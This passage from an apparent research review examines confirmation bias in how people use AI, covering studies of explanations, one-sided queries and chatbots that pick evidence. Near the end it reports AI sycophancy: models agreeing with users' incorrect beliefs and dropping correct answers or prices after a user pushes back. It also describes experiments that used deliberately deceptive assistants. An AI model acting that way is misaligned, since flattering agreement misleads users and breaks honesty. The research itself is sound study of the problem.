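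The number of clips watched would not have identified this student. Only one of the eight kept a partly correct hypothesis without proposing another, so that is probably the student in question. That student watched 24 clips, the median for the group. Another student watched only eight clips but rejected a first hypothesis and found the right trigger. The student who watched the most, 108 clips, could not choose which ones to see. Her first hypotheses included the right trigger, but she ended with a less exact answer. She complained that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

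Which clips people watch may therefore matter more than how many, as with the triples in Wason's number puzzle. To find out whether the lane mattered, a student needed clips showing the car above another car in a different lane. One student asked for those as well as clips that fitted the hypothesis.

In a much larger experiment, researchers recorded whether people went back to a video to check an AI's answer. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports on 917 people who were asked a total of 8,253 questions about news and history videos. Some participants had only the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant that had analysed them. For some participants, the assistant gave false answers in the last of three rounds. The researchers counted the relevant part of a video as watched if a participant had played more than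 half of that part, and they recorded whether this happened before or after the participant used the AI.

Participants with the helpful assistant asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9 per cent of questions about short videos and 9.9 per cent of questions about long ones. With the deceptive assistant, these figures rose to 15.7 and 13.8 per cent. When the assistant was deceptive, people who had not watched the relevant part were right only about 20 per cent of the time. Those who had watched it did much better, and were only five to nine percentage points less accurate than people who had watched it without any AI. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with both assistants.

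Møller and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answers before they used the AI, so we can't tell whether the AI's answers agreed with what participants already thought. Some participants may have checked because a false answer conflicted with something they remembered from the news, or because anyone would have found it implausible. The experiment shows that researchers can measure watching and checking on a large scale, but it doesn't test confirmation bias. If participants had guessed each answer first, researchers could have used the same logs to see whether participants went back to the video less often when the AI agreed with their guess.

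### Eye movements and signals from the body

Boonprakong and colleagues looked for signs of confirmation bias in reading time and bodily responses. Their participants read political and social statements, not AI outputs, on subjects such as climate change and feminism. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, a wristband measured sweating through the skin's electrical conductance, and forehead sensors measured blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

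In the first experiment, 33 people spent longer on statements that contradicted their views, and their eyes paused on those statements more often. However, anyone who reads for longer will make more pauses. In a second experiment, with 31 people, the researchers divided the number of eye movements by the reading time, and the difference between agreeing and contradicting statements disappeared. Reading times still differed slightly, at 12.9 seconds for contradicting statements and 12.4 for agreeing ones.

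Even this gap may have come from the statements themselves. A large majority of participants took the same side on most of the issues. In the second experiment, for instance, 28 of the 31 thought humans were mainly responsible for climate change and only one disagreed. The statements that contradicted participants' views were therefore mostly the same for everyone, and they may have been harder to read. Edwards and Smith avoided this problem by choosing issues that divided their students.

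The bodily measures showed no clear overall difference in the second experiment. Among people with little interest in a topic, blood oxygen was higher during the first few seconds of a contradicting statement, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers made 27 comparisons for each group of participants (three measures over three periods, with three window lengths for each period), so one or two would probably seem significant by chance.

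They also trained software to tell from eye movements and bodily signals whether a statement agreed with the reader's view. It was right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even a perfect version would detect only disagreement, not bias, because a reader who weighs an opposing argument fairly also disagrees with it at first. To detect bias, the software would have to learn from examples of biased and unbiased reading, and Boonprakong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to obtain reliable examples of when bias has occurred.

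### Separating bias from sensible effort

None of these traces identifies confirmation bias alone, since a fair-minded person could produce any of them.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related limit on what anyone can learn by watching people's choices. They model a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes a fifth of its failures for successes. The option will seem to her to succeed 60 per cent of the time, so she will choose exactly as an accurate user would if it really did succeed that often. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two users apart.

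This proof applies to a fixed misperception. In confirmation bias, the user becomes more likely to overlook an option's failures as she grows surer that it is good. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether her choices alone would reveal this. But they prove that if she is already sure enough of an option, an observer could detect the bias by making that option fail many times in a row. An accurate user would eventually give it up, while a biased one would probably stick with it. Their model covers choices, not attention, but it supports the idea that researchers should control what people see instead of only watching how they respond.

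A good test would record both where people look and whether they catch mistakes. Participants would answer a question and then see an AI output that agreed with or contradicted their answer. The output's explanation would contain the same factual error in both cases. The researchers would log whether each participant looked at the sentence containing the error, or watched the clip that exposed it, and whether they noticed the error.

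The researchers would also have to make checking equally worthwhile whether the AI agreed with participants or contradicted them. They could choose cases so that the AI was wrong equally often either way, and tell participants so. If participants still looked at the error less often and missed it more often when the AI agreed with them, saving effort would no longer be a good explanation. If they looked at the error equally often but still missed it more often when the AI agreed, the bias would lie in how they interpreted what they saw.

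## Explanations and what users already believe

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers, so a user can accept an answer and still find the reasons absurd. Most research on this uses feature-based explanations, which list the facts an AI used and how much each one raised or lowered its prediction. For example, if an AI estimates an apartment's price, "balcony: +$500" means the balcony raised the estimate by $500.

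An explanation can agree or conflict with several beliefs at once. Suppose an estate agent has a belief about this case (the apartment is worth $400,000), one about how the world works (balconies add a lot to prices), and one about the AI (it does badly on old buildings). If the AI also estimates $400,000 but gives the balcony no weight, its estimate matches her belief about the case, but its reasoning conflicts with her belief about balconies.

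Most of the experiments described so far, including the symptom-checker experiment, tested beliefs about the case. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested beliefs about how the world works. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, were interested in clinicians' beliefs about individual patients but did not record those beliefs. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, tested beliefs about the AI.

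### Lending money to strangers

In the first of Bauer and colleagues' two experiments, 607 laypeople played an investment game. Each player started with 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and whether they had older siblings. She could keep the money or invest it with the borrower, who could either repay her, leaving her with 20, or keep everything, leaving her with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay.

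Each player made 10 decisions alone and then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Some players also saw a coloured bar for each trait, showing how far it had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment. The bars came from LIME, a method that makes slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the AI's predictions for them. Finally, players decided alone again about the first 10 borrowers. They got no feedback along the way.

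The researchers inferred players' beliefs about each trait from how strongly it predicted the players' choices, rather than asking them. They compared players who saw explanations with those who saw only predictions.

At first, players gave most weight to agreeableness. The explanations put almost no weight on it, and emphasised competitiveness (as a bad sign) and patience (as a good one). Players already viewed both traits this way, but less strongly. After the AI was removed, those who had seen explanations gave competitiveness about 149 per cent more weight than before and patience 59 per cent more. They gave agreeableness 45 per cent less weight while they could see the explanations, but returned to their old weighting afterwards. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on how players weighted any trait.

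Bauer and colleagues conclude that players strengthened the beliefs that the explanations confirmed and kept the one that the explanations contradicted. But the confirmed traits also had the longest bars, so players may have remembered a long bar better than a very short one. Players also more than doubled the weight they put on competitiveness, which is a large change of mind, even if in a direction they already favoured.

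The explanations made players' decisions worse here. In the last stage, players who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for players who had seen only predictions. This was partly because the explanations had made them too wary of the most competitive borrowers. Before seeing the AI, players invested with these borrowers 56 per cent of the time and with the others 70 per cent of the time. By the end, players who had seen explanations invested with the most competitive borrowers only 45 per cent of the time, even though 77 per cent of those borrowers repaid, almost as many as the 80 per cent among the rest. This resembles a false confirmation, except that the mistake was about a type of person rather than one borrower.

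The lower accuracy doesn't measure bias, though. Nearly 80 per cent of borrowers repaid, so a player who always invested would have been right more often than the AI, which was right 69 per cent of the time. Anything that gave players more reasons not to invest would have cost them money, whether or not it agreed with what they already thought.

### Property experts

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Its 153 participants had worked in the German property industry for an average of almost 14 years. They valued apartments that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. For each of four apartments, they used sliders to set how much each attribute added to or took off the price per square metre, up to €2,500 either way, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

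Participants then valued eight other apartments. Some participants had no help, some saw an AI's price prediction, and some saw both the prediction and estimates of how much each attribute had contributed to it, calculated with a method called SHAP. Afterwards, everyone set the sliders again for the original four apartments.

Experts who saw no AI output changed their stated beliefs by an average of €166, which is how much such answers vary without AI. Experts who saw only predictions changed theirs by €165, and those who also saw explanations changed theirs by €299. The studies of pathologists and ear specialists did not include a comparison group without AI output.

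To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as fitting an expert's belief if both had the same sign, such as a positive value for a balcony. About half of the explanations fit. The table shows how much weight experts gave the explanation in their final beliefs. A weight of 0.30 means that an explanation €100 higher went with a final belief €30 higher.

| Expert's confidence in the initial belief | Weight on contradicting explanations | Weight on fitting explanations |
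|---|---|---|
| All levels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low (1 to 3) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High (4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Confident and unconfident experts gave fitting explanations the same weight, but the confident experts largely dismissed contradicting ones. The gap in weight between fitting and contradicting explanations is statistically significant overall and among confident beliefs, but not among unconfident ones. However, the difference between the confident gap (0.30) and the unconfident gap (0.11) could be due to chance, since it is 0.19 with a standard error of about 0.12 if the groups are treated as independent.

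Careless use of the sliders probably didn't create the overall gap. Suppose an expert drags the balcony slider the wrong way by mistake and gets it right the second time. If the explanation is roughly accurate, it will contradict her first answer, and her correction will look like a move towards the explanation. Slips like this would make people look more open to contradiction than they are.

Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' theorem would give the same weight to explanations that fit her beliefs and explanations that contradict them. This is true if she knows how reliable the explanations are. If she doesn't, a figure far from her own belief is a reason to doubt the source, and contradicting figures will usually be farther away. The main results held when the researchers counted an explanation as fitting only if it was close to the initial belief, but this stricter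 definition makes it even harder to tell a dislike of contradiction from a distrust of distant figures.

Sensible distrust fits part of the table well. An expert who is sure that balconies add €400 has more reason to doubt an explanation of −€300 than an expert who is guessing. Distrust fits less well with the weight of 0.45 on explanations that match the expert's belief, since an expert who is already sure should rely less on any explanation. That weight is the best evidence of bias in the experiment, although it comes from only 222 confident beliefs.

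### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

The experts also valued one last apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters had counted for about +€652 and a low share for about −€613, a difference of €1,265.

| Help received earlier | Average estimate, low Green share | Average estimate, high Green share |
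|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen explanations put the difference in Chemnitz at almost €3,000, more than twice what the AI had shown them for the other cities. This result came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. Each expert valued only one Chemnitz apartment, so the averages are imprecise, and the effect for districts with many Green voters is only marginally significant. Experts who had seen explanations were not significantly less accurate in their estimates than the others.

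Bauer and colleagues did not test whether beliefs that an explanation had confirmed carried over more than beliefs it had changed. The Chemnitz estimates therefore show only that people apply an AI's reasons outside the place where the AI learned them, which would make any bias in what they accept do more harm.

### Rejecting an explanation that looks wrong

A person who ignores an implausible explanation may be protecting a mistaken belief or correctly recognizing that the AI is faulty. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), participants explored a tool that estimated the risk of type 2 diabetes. One became less confident in the tool after finding that smoking didn't change the estimate. Another saw the estimated risk rise as weight fell, and said they would have trusted the tool more "if it did what I thought it was going to do".

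Smoking is a risk factor for type 2 diabetes, so that remark can be reasonable even though it sounds like confirmation bias. A user who knows about the risk should trust the tool less when it shows no effect of smoking, just as she should trust an AI less after it contradicts an answer she is sure of.

An explanation can also misdescribe an AI that works well. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways this happens. Some methods generate random data, so they can explain the same prediction differently each time. LIME and SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction even when both are working as intended. Feature-based explanations also often ignore connections between features. The diabetes tool might give smoking no weight because some other fact about the user already carries the same information, and a user could easily wrongly conclude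 that smoking is harmless.

The same problem affects the investment game. Bauer and colleagues chose all ten traits, including agreeableness, because they correlated with repayment. Agreeableness may have added little to the AI's predictions beyond the other nine traits, but that doesn't make it irrelevant. Players who went back to relying on it were not clearly wrong, although they may have relied on it too much.

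Checking explanations against one's own beliefs misses false explanations that sound right. Bove and colleagues warn that users may accept a misleading explanation without noticing anything wrong. A player who already distrusted competitive people had no reason to question a long bar next to "competitiveness". So a user can be right to reject each implausible explanation and still end up with biased beliefs, because she never examines the plausible ones. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need explanations they know to be true or false, with plausible and implausible examples of each.

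### Admitting cancer patients with COVID-19

Wysocki and colleagues asked 23 healthcare professionals, mostly doctors, whether to admit or discharge ten invented cancer patients with COVID-19. An AI tool called CORONET gave each patient a severity score from 0 to 3 and recommended admission or discharge. For the last five patients, participants also saw an explanation, consisting of a chart of the features behind the score and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones.

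With the score alone, participants took a median of 48 seconds when their decision matched the recommendation and 61 when it didn't. With explanations, the figures were 38 and 84 seconds. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in this and suggest that clinicians used the explanations to justify decisions they had already made.

The experiment can't show that, because participants saw the recommendation before making any decision. A doctor who would have admitted a patient but followed the AI's advice to discharge counts as agreeing with it. The researchers base their suggestion on these times and on an early version of Bauer and colleagues' work, whose participants were not clinicians.

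The times have other explanations too. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, so participants had more practice by the time the explanations appeared, which may be why they agreed with the AI more quickly. The patients also differed. By design, the tool was wrong about two of them, because it considers only the severity of COVID-19 and ignores cancer emergencies. One of the two, Christine, had recently had chemotherapy and needed admission. Twelve participants overruled the tool to admit her, and those decisions were probably about half of all the decisions against it in the last five cases. The 84 seconds may therefore mostly reflect how long participants spent thinking about Christine.

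Explanations do not seem to have worked by reassuring clinicians: 22 per cent said they felt more reassured with explanations than without, and 35 per cent said they felt less so. Explanations did not clearly help them catch the tool's mistakes either. Fifty-two per cent overruled the tool when it was wrong about Christine and gave an explanation, compared with 35 per cent when it was wrong about Daniel and gave none. But the two patients had different problems, which may account for the difference.

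### Explanations written by language models

Newer experiments use explanations written in ordinary sentences, and some record what people believed before reading them. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), 213 Americans judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. Most of them then read explanations by the language model GPT-4o and judged again. One type of explanation discussed the claim's wording, and the other discussed who had made the claim and in what setting. The researchers left out the model's verdict, so participants saw only its reasons.

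| Explanations | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Wording only | 73% |
| Speaker and setting only | 71% |
| Both, pointing the same way | 85% |
| Both, pointing opposite ways | 61% |

If the groups started out about equally accurate, people who read two agreeing explanations must have changed at least 27 of every 100 answers. They were evidently not very attached to their first judgments, even on a subject as contentious as COVID-19. Most may never have thought about these particular claims.

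The conflicting explanations left room for bias because everyone could find one that supported their first answer. Accuracy stayed close to that of people who had read no explanation. This would happen if people picked the explanation they liked and kept their answer, but also if they read both fairly and decided that the two cancelled out.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that recorded how familiar people were with each claim. They had no prior familiarity in 58 per cent of cases. People who knew something about a claim relied more on their own knowledge. Their agreement with the AI was two to four points lower in all three versions of the experiment (no explanation, an explanation of the verdict, and an explanation of the AI's uncertainty), but the difference was not significant. Familiarity is a poor substitute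 for belief in a test of confirmation bias, because someone who has heard a claim may have believed or rejected it. If the AI agreed with some of these people and contradicted others, opposite effects could have cancelled out.

### First impressions of an AI

Users also form beliefs about the AI itself, and these can affect how they treat its later answers. Nourani and colleagues tested this with a system that recognised activities in cooking videos. Students searched 30 videos to decide whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. If a student searched for "cut, carrot", the system would sort the videos into matches and non-matches.

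The system was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on its strengths, four on its weaknesses, and one checked that students were paying attention. All 110 students in the analysis got the same rules, but about half saw the system's strengths first and the rest saw its weaknesses first. In each group, about half saw explanations, which showed the parts of a video that each match was based on and the system's confidence in what it had detected.

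Students who saw the system's strengths first got more of the rules wrong. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, arguing that early successes led students to trust the system when they shouldn't have. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated how well the system recognised what it was good at, and were less sure of those estimates.

By Bayes' theorem, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion regardless of its order. The students who underestimated the system had seen its successes most recently, so they weren't just remembering the latest results. This makes the experiment a fairly good test of whether first impressions distort later learning. But students chose their own searches, so the two groups didn't see exactly the same evidence. Those who saw the system's weaknesses first also reported using the explanations less. They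 may have judged the system's later successes unfairly, or they may have looked at less of the evidence that would have changed their minds.

The errors are harder to interpret. Students who started with the strengths reached the hardest rules last, when they may have been tired or keen to finish. The researchers count errors across all the rules together, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from trust. The order of the rules explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in errors and made no detectable difference to how many searches students ran.

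Explanations did not remove the effect of order. They made students more confident that they could predict what the system would recognise, but students predicted correctly only 60 per cent of the time with or without them. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. People who are confident in a poor understanding of an AI may see little reason to revise it.

*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), by the same researchers, reports the same experiment, so it is not a replication. It links first impressions to confirmation bias, since people may gather information that fits what they first assumed. It also suggests why students in both groups judged the system's weaknesses about equally well. Students could easily spot a false match among the few videos the system had found, but they could notice a missed match only by searching the much longer list of videos it had rejected.

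Users may form their impressions of AI long before an experiment begins. In the student drop-out experiment, Spillner and colleagues found that people with previous experience of AI were less willing to change their answers when the AI contradicted them. If earlier systems had often misled them, they had learned this reluctance from experience, but it may have had little to do with the new system's accuracy.

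## Questions users ask and answers they choose to read

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the AI output would be about, and participants only responded to it. Chatbot users usually start by writing a question. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her might ask, "What are the health risks of caffeine?" An accurate answer will mostly list risks, so she may judge it fairly and still end up surer than she should be.

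A chatbot may agree with a user because she asked a one-sided question, or because the model adjusted its answer towards what she seemed to think. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear. The two causes are hard to separate in an ordinary conversation.

### Scoring questions, sources and attitudes

Researchers measure bias in questions by reading each one and judging which side it favours. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) grades questions on five levels by how firmly they assume a claim. From lowest to highest, the levels are neutral requests for information, questions that hint at a belief, questions that take the claim for granted, requests for an article supporting it, and demands for such an article with citations.

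Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared each question with the view that the participant had reported beforehand:

confirmatory-query score = (questions favouring the participant's view − questions favouring the other side) / all questions

Someone who asks two questions that favour her view, one that favours the other side and one neutral question scores 25 per cent. A high score does not prove bias, since a pregnant woman who asks only about the risks of caffeine may not need to know about its benefits.

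Researchers can also count how many of the sources a person opens support her view. This works better for web searches than for chatbots, because chatbot users open few sources. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiments clicked an average of 0.43 references per session.

Researchers measure attitude change by asking for people's views before and after the search, and they score movement further towards a person's original side as positive. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, sorts the outcomes into five kinds. People may reverse their view to match the AI's, hold it more strongly after the AI agrees, hold it less strongly after the AI disagrees, keep it unchanged, or move away from the AI's position. An average can hide these differences, because one person becoming more certain can cancel out another becoming less certain.

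### Chat compared with web search

Sharma and colleagues asked 115 Americans to research one of three contested issues, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Forty used a web search page, 38 used a chatbot built on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each issue, all three systems drew on the same 47 articles, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and nine neutral. At the end, participants rated two new articles, one from each side.

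| | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory-query score | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Attitude change towards original side (six-point scale) | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus sentences against it | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Agreement with the agreeing article minus the contradicting one (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions, but the difference is only about half a question per person, since they asked about 3.5 each. Some of the difference may come from how people write, because a full sentence typed to a chatbot often reveals the user's view and a web search like "sanctuary cities funding" doesn't. Sharma and colleagues did find that questions to the chatbot were wordier and more expressive.

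Web users could also be selective in choosing which articles to open. They opened an average of 4.48 articles that supported their view and 3.28 that opposed it. The difference is about 15 per cent of the non-neutral articles they opened, which is close to the chatbot users' score for questions. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the question score includes neutral questions. Still, web users may have been about as selective in choosing articles as chatbot users were in asking questions.

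Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading answers that supported their view and 79 seconds reading opposing answers. But they had asked for more supporting answers, so they had more of them to read.

The chatbot users' questions did not noticeably affect their attitudes or essays. Sharma and colleagues base their claim of greater polarization on the ratings of the two new articles, where chatbot users showed a stronger preference than web users for the one that agreed with them. But web users had just opened nearly eight articles from both sides, which may have made them more tolerant of an opposing one. If so, the difference in ratings reflects a benefit of web search more than a harm of chatbots.

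### A chatbot that takes sides

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned 148 new participants to a chatbot that favoured their view or one that opposed it. They instructed each chatbot to lean one way and removed the articles that supported the other side. They used the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment as a neutral comparison group.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
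|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory-query score | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude change towards original side | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus sentences against it | 52% | 35% | 16% |

Participants who used the agreeing chatbot scored nearly three times as high as the neutral group, a difference of about one standard deviation. They had no reason to be more biased than the others at the start, so the chatbot's answers must have shaped their later questions. One participant in these experiments wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which reads like a reply to an offer from the chatbot. A score for a whole conversation therefore mixes the user's leanings with the model's. Scoring only first questions would measure the user's contribution more cleanly, because people write them before they see any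 answer.

Attitudes moved by about a quarter of a point with the agreeing chatbot, and the difference from the neutral group was just short of statistical significance. Participants noticed when the chatbot opposed them, but they rated the agreeing chatbot as hardly more slanted than the neutral one. The opposing chatbot made participants' essays more balanced, but not the questions they asked.

### Narrow searches

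In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) separated the two contributions more carefully, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first tested whether beliefs affect what people search for. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned.

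Between 9 and 34 per cent of the search terms leaned one way or the other, depending on the topic. People's beliefs weakly predicted the direction, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. When another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, so beliefs accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in search terms. Only 8 per cent of these people said they had wanted to confirm what they believed. Excluding them hardly changed the correlation, so people can search one-sidedly without meaning to, or at least without admitting it.

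Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT 3.5's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", instead of letting them choose the question. Afterwards, beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates differed by about half a standard deviation, in the direction of the query, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. This difference is not evidence of bias in how people read, because anyone who learns something from a one-sided answer will move towards it.

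The wording of the query alone did not have this effect. In a separate test, the researchers told 251 people they were seeing results for a search on caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same balanced results. Beliefs did not differ between the three groups.

The equivalent difference with Google was larger for nuclear energy (1.39 standard deviations), smaller for crime (0.29) and about the same for gas prices (0.54). These results do not clearly show that a chatbot's answers are more one-sided than a page of links.

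Another study found that people's own search terms explained little of why their beliefs persisted. In it, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half searched Google with their own term, and the rest all used the balanced term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief went with 0.64 extra points of final belief among people who used their own term, compared with 0.55 among those who used the balanced one. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7 per cent. Much of the remaining persistence may be reasonable, since one page of results shouldn't erase everything a person already knew about caffeine.

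Leung and Urminsky also built two chatbots from ChatGPT to answer questions about age and mental ability. The 793 participants wrote their own questions. One chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer of the same length. Participants who received balanced answers ended up more positive about how mental abilities change with age than those who received the most relevant answers (3.98 against 3.40, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations). They rated the answers as no less useful or relevant.

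This shows that the model can offset a one-sided question. Because participants rated their beliefs only after reading, it doesn't show whether the balanced answers moved them away from their earlier beliefs. Balanced answers also aren't always more accurate. If most evidence points to decline, an answer that gives equal space to both sides could leave people too optimistic.

Some AI search tools already broaden questions. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing did not do this consistently, and a study of caffeine searches on Bing reproduced the original effect.

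### Judging each piece of evidence and keeping the belief

A user who receives a balanced answer can still read it one-sidedly. In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) measured bias in how people treated individual snippets of text and in their overall belief. They also varied whether people interacted with AI and whether they received guidance on prompts. Bias persisted strongly in overall belief, and neither the AI nor the guidance changed it significantly. The AI identified credible information better than groups of people did.

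Hinduja and colleagues describe this as research in progress, so the findings are preliminary. Measuring both levels is a good idea, because people can rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still move towards it, as in the disputes over the death-penalty experiment. But a belief can persist without bias, since someone who reads equally strong snippets for and against her view has no reason to change it. To show bias, a study would have to compare how far people's beliefs moved with how far the credible snippets should have moved them.

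When people question a chatbot freely, confirmation bias can also be hard to distinguish from reasonable distrust. In *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making*, Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues asked 12 students to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then after questioning ChatGPT in their own words. The researchers report signs of confirmation bias, which they suggest might be weaker when people involve the AI in understanding the problem from the start. But ChatGPT was right only 49 per cent of the time, while the students were right 54 per cent of the time alone and 53 per cent afterwards. Because the students learned the correct answer after each decision, they could find out that the chatbot was no better than chance, and it would have been sensible to ignore it when it disagreed with them.

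### A chatbot that picks the evidence

Batista and Griffiths ran the even-numbers version of Wason's puzzle with a chatbot, GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two triples from the chatbot. After each triple, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions for choosing triples.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
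|---|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot affected participants much as it did when the researchers told it to give triples that fit participants' guesses. In another group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but gave it no instructions about triples, and 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule. Praise therefore did no detectable harm beyond that of the chatbot's usual behaviour, and the choice of triples seems to matter more.

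The difference in discovery rates between people shown triples that fitted their guess and people shown triples that conflicted with it could be due to chance. The evidence that confidence fell in the random group is much stronger. About 16 per cent of that group gave no final rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose triples fitted their guesses. Even if everyone without a final rating had kept the same confidence, the average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

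A rational person could be misled, as in this small example. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 40 per cent chance that it is "any even numbers", and that the numbers go no higher than 20. Eight triples fit the narrow rule, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20, while 1,000 fit the broad one. If someone draws a triple at random from those that fit the true rule, the chance of drawing 8-10-12 is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. Seeing it should multiply the user's odds for the narrow rule by 125, which raises her confidence from 60 to 99.5 per cent.

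Suppose the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because she had guessed "going up by two". The chatbot would have shown her that triple whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing about the rule and her confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If she mistakes the triple for a random draw, her confidence will rise to 99.5 per cent even if her arithmetic is correct.

Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that many such users, as a group, get no closer to the truth. Suppose 60 per cent of them guess the narrow rule and 40 per cent the broad one, in line with their beliefs, and the chatbot gives each a random triple that fits their guess. The first group becomes almost certain of the narrow rule. Nearly everyone in the second group sees a triple that rules out the narrow rule, such as 14-2-8. Average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 60 per cent, but almost all the users are now sure which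 rule is right.

The experiment can't distinguish confirmation bias from this mistake about the triples' source, because the researchers never showed people the same triples with the source correctly described. Given that description, a rational user would stop gaining confidence from triples chosen to fit her guess, but a biased user might not.

### How far models follow the user

Batista and Griffiths cite 2025 tests that measured how often models agree with users who are wrong. When a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is X", models from seven families agreed with an incorrect belief 64 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 47 to 95 per cent. In another set of tests, on mathematical and medical questions, models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

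A model may agree with a user's guess because it treats the guess as a request for supporting examples, or because it continues the conversation consistently with what the user wrote. Training on people's ratings may also reward agreement. Batista and Griffiths did not test which of these explains their chatbot's behaviour.

Researchers can isolate the model's contribution by leaving out the user. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) reports more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. The shirt cost $12 to make, and similar shirts sold for $40 to $95. When given no suggestion, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended about $64 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini about $57.

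The researchers then added a sentence suggesting a particular price and attributed it to a source, which ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. The model received the suggestion either before it answered or afterwards, in a message that began "Are you sure". For suggestions made beforehand, the table shows the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the suggested price that the average recommendation moved, calculated here from the published averages. For suggestions made afterwards, it shows how often the model adopted the exact price after one challenge.

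| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Weight of advice, Claude | Weight of advice, GPT | Adopted after challenge, Claude | Adopted after challenge, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52 / $47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| $160 / $160 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 12.6% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

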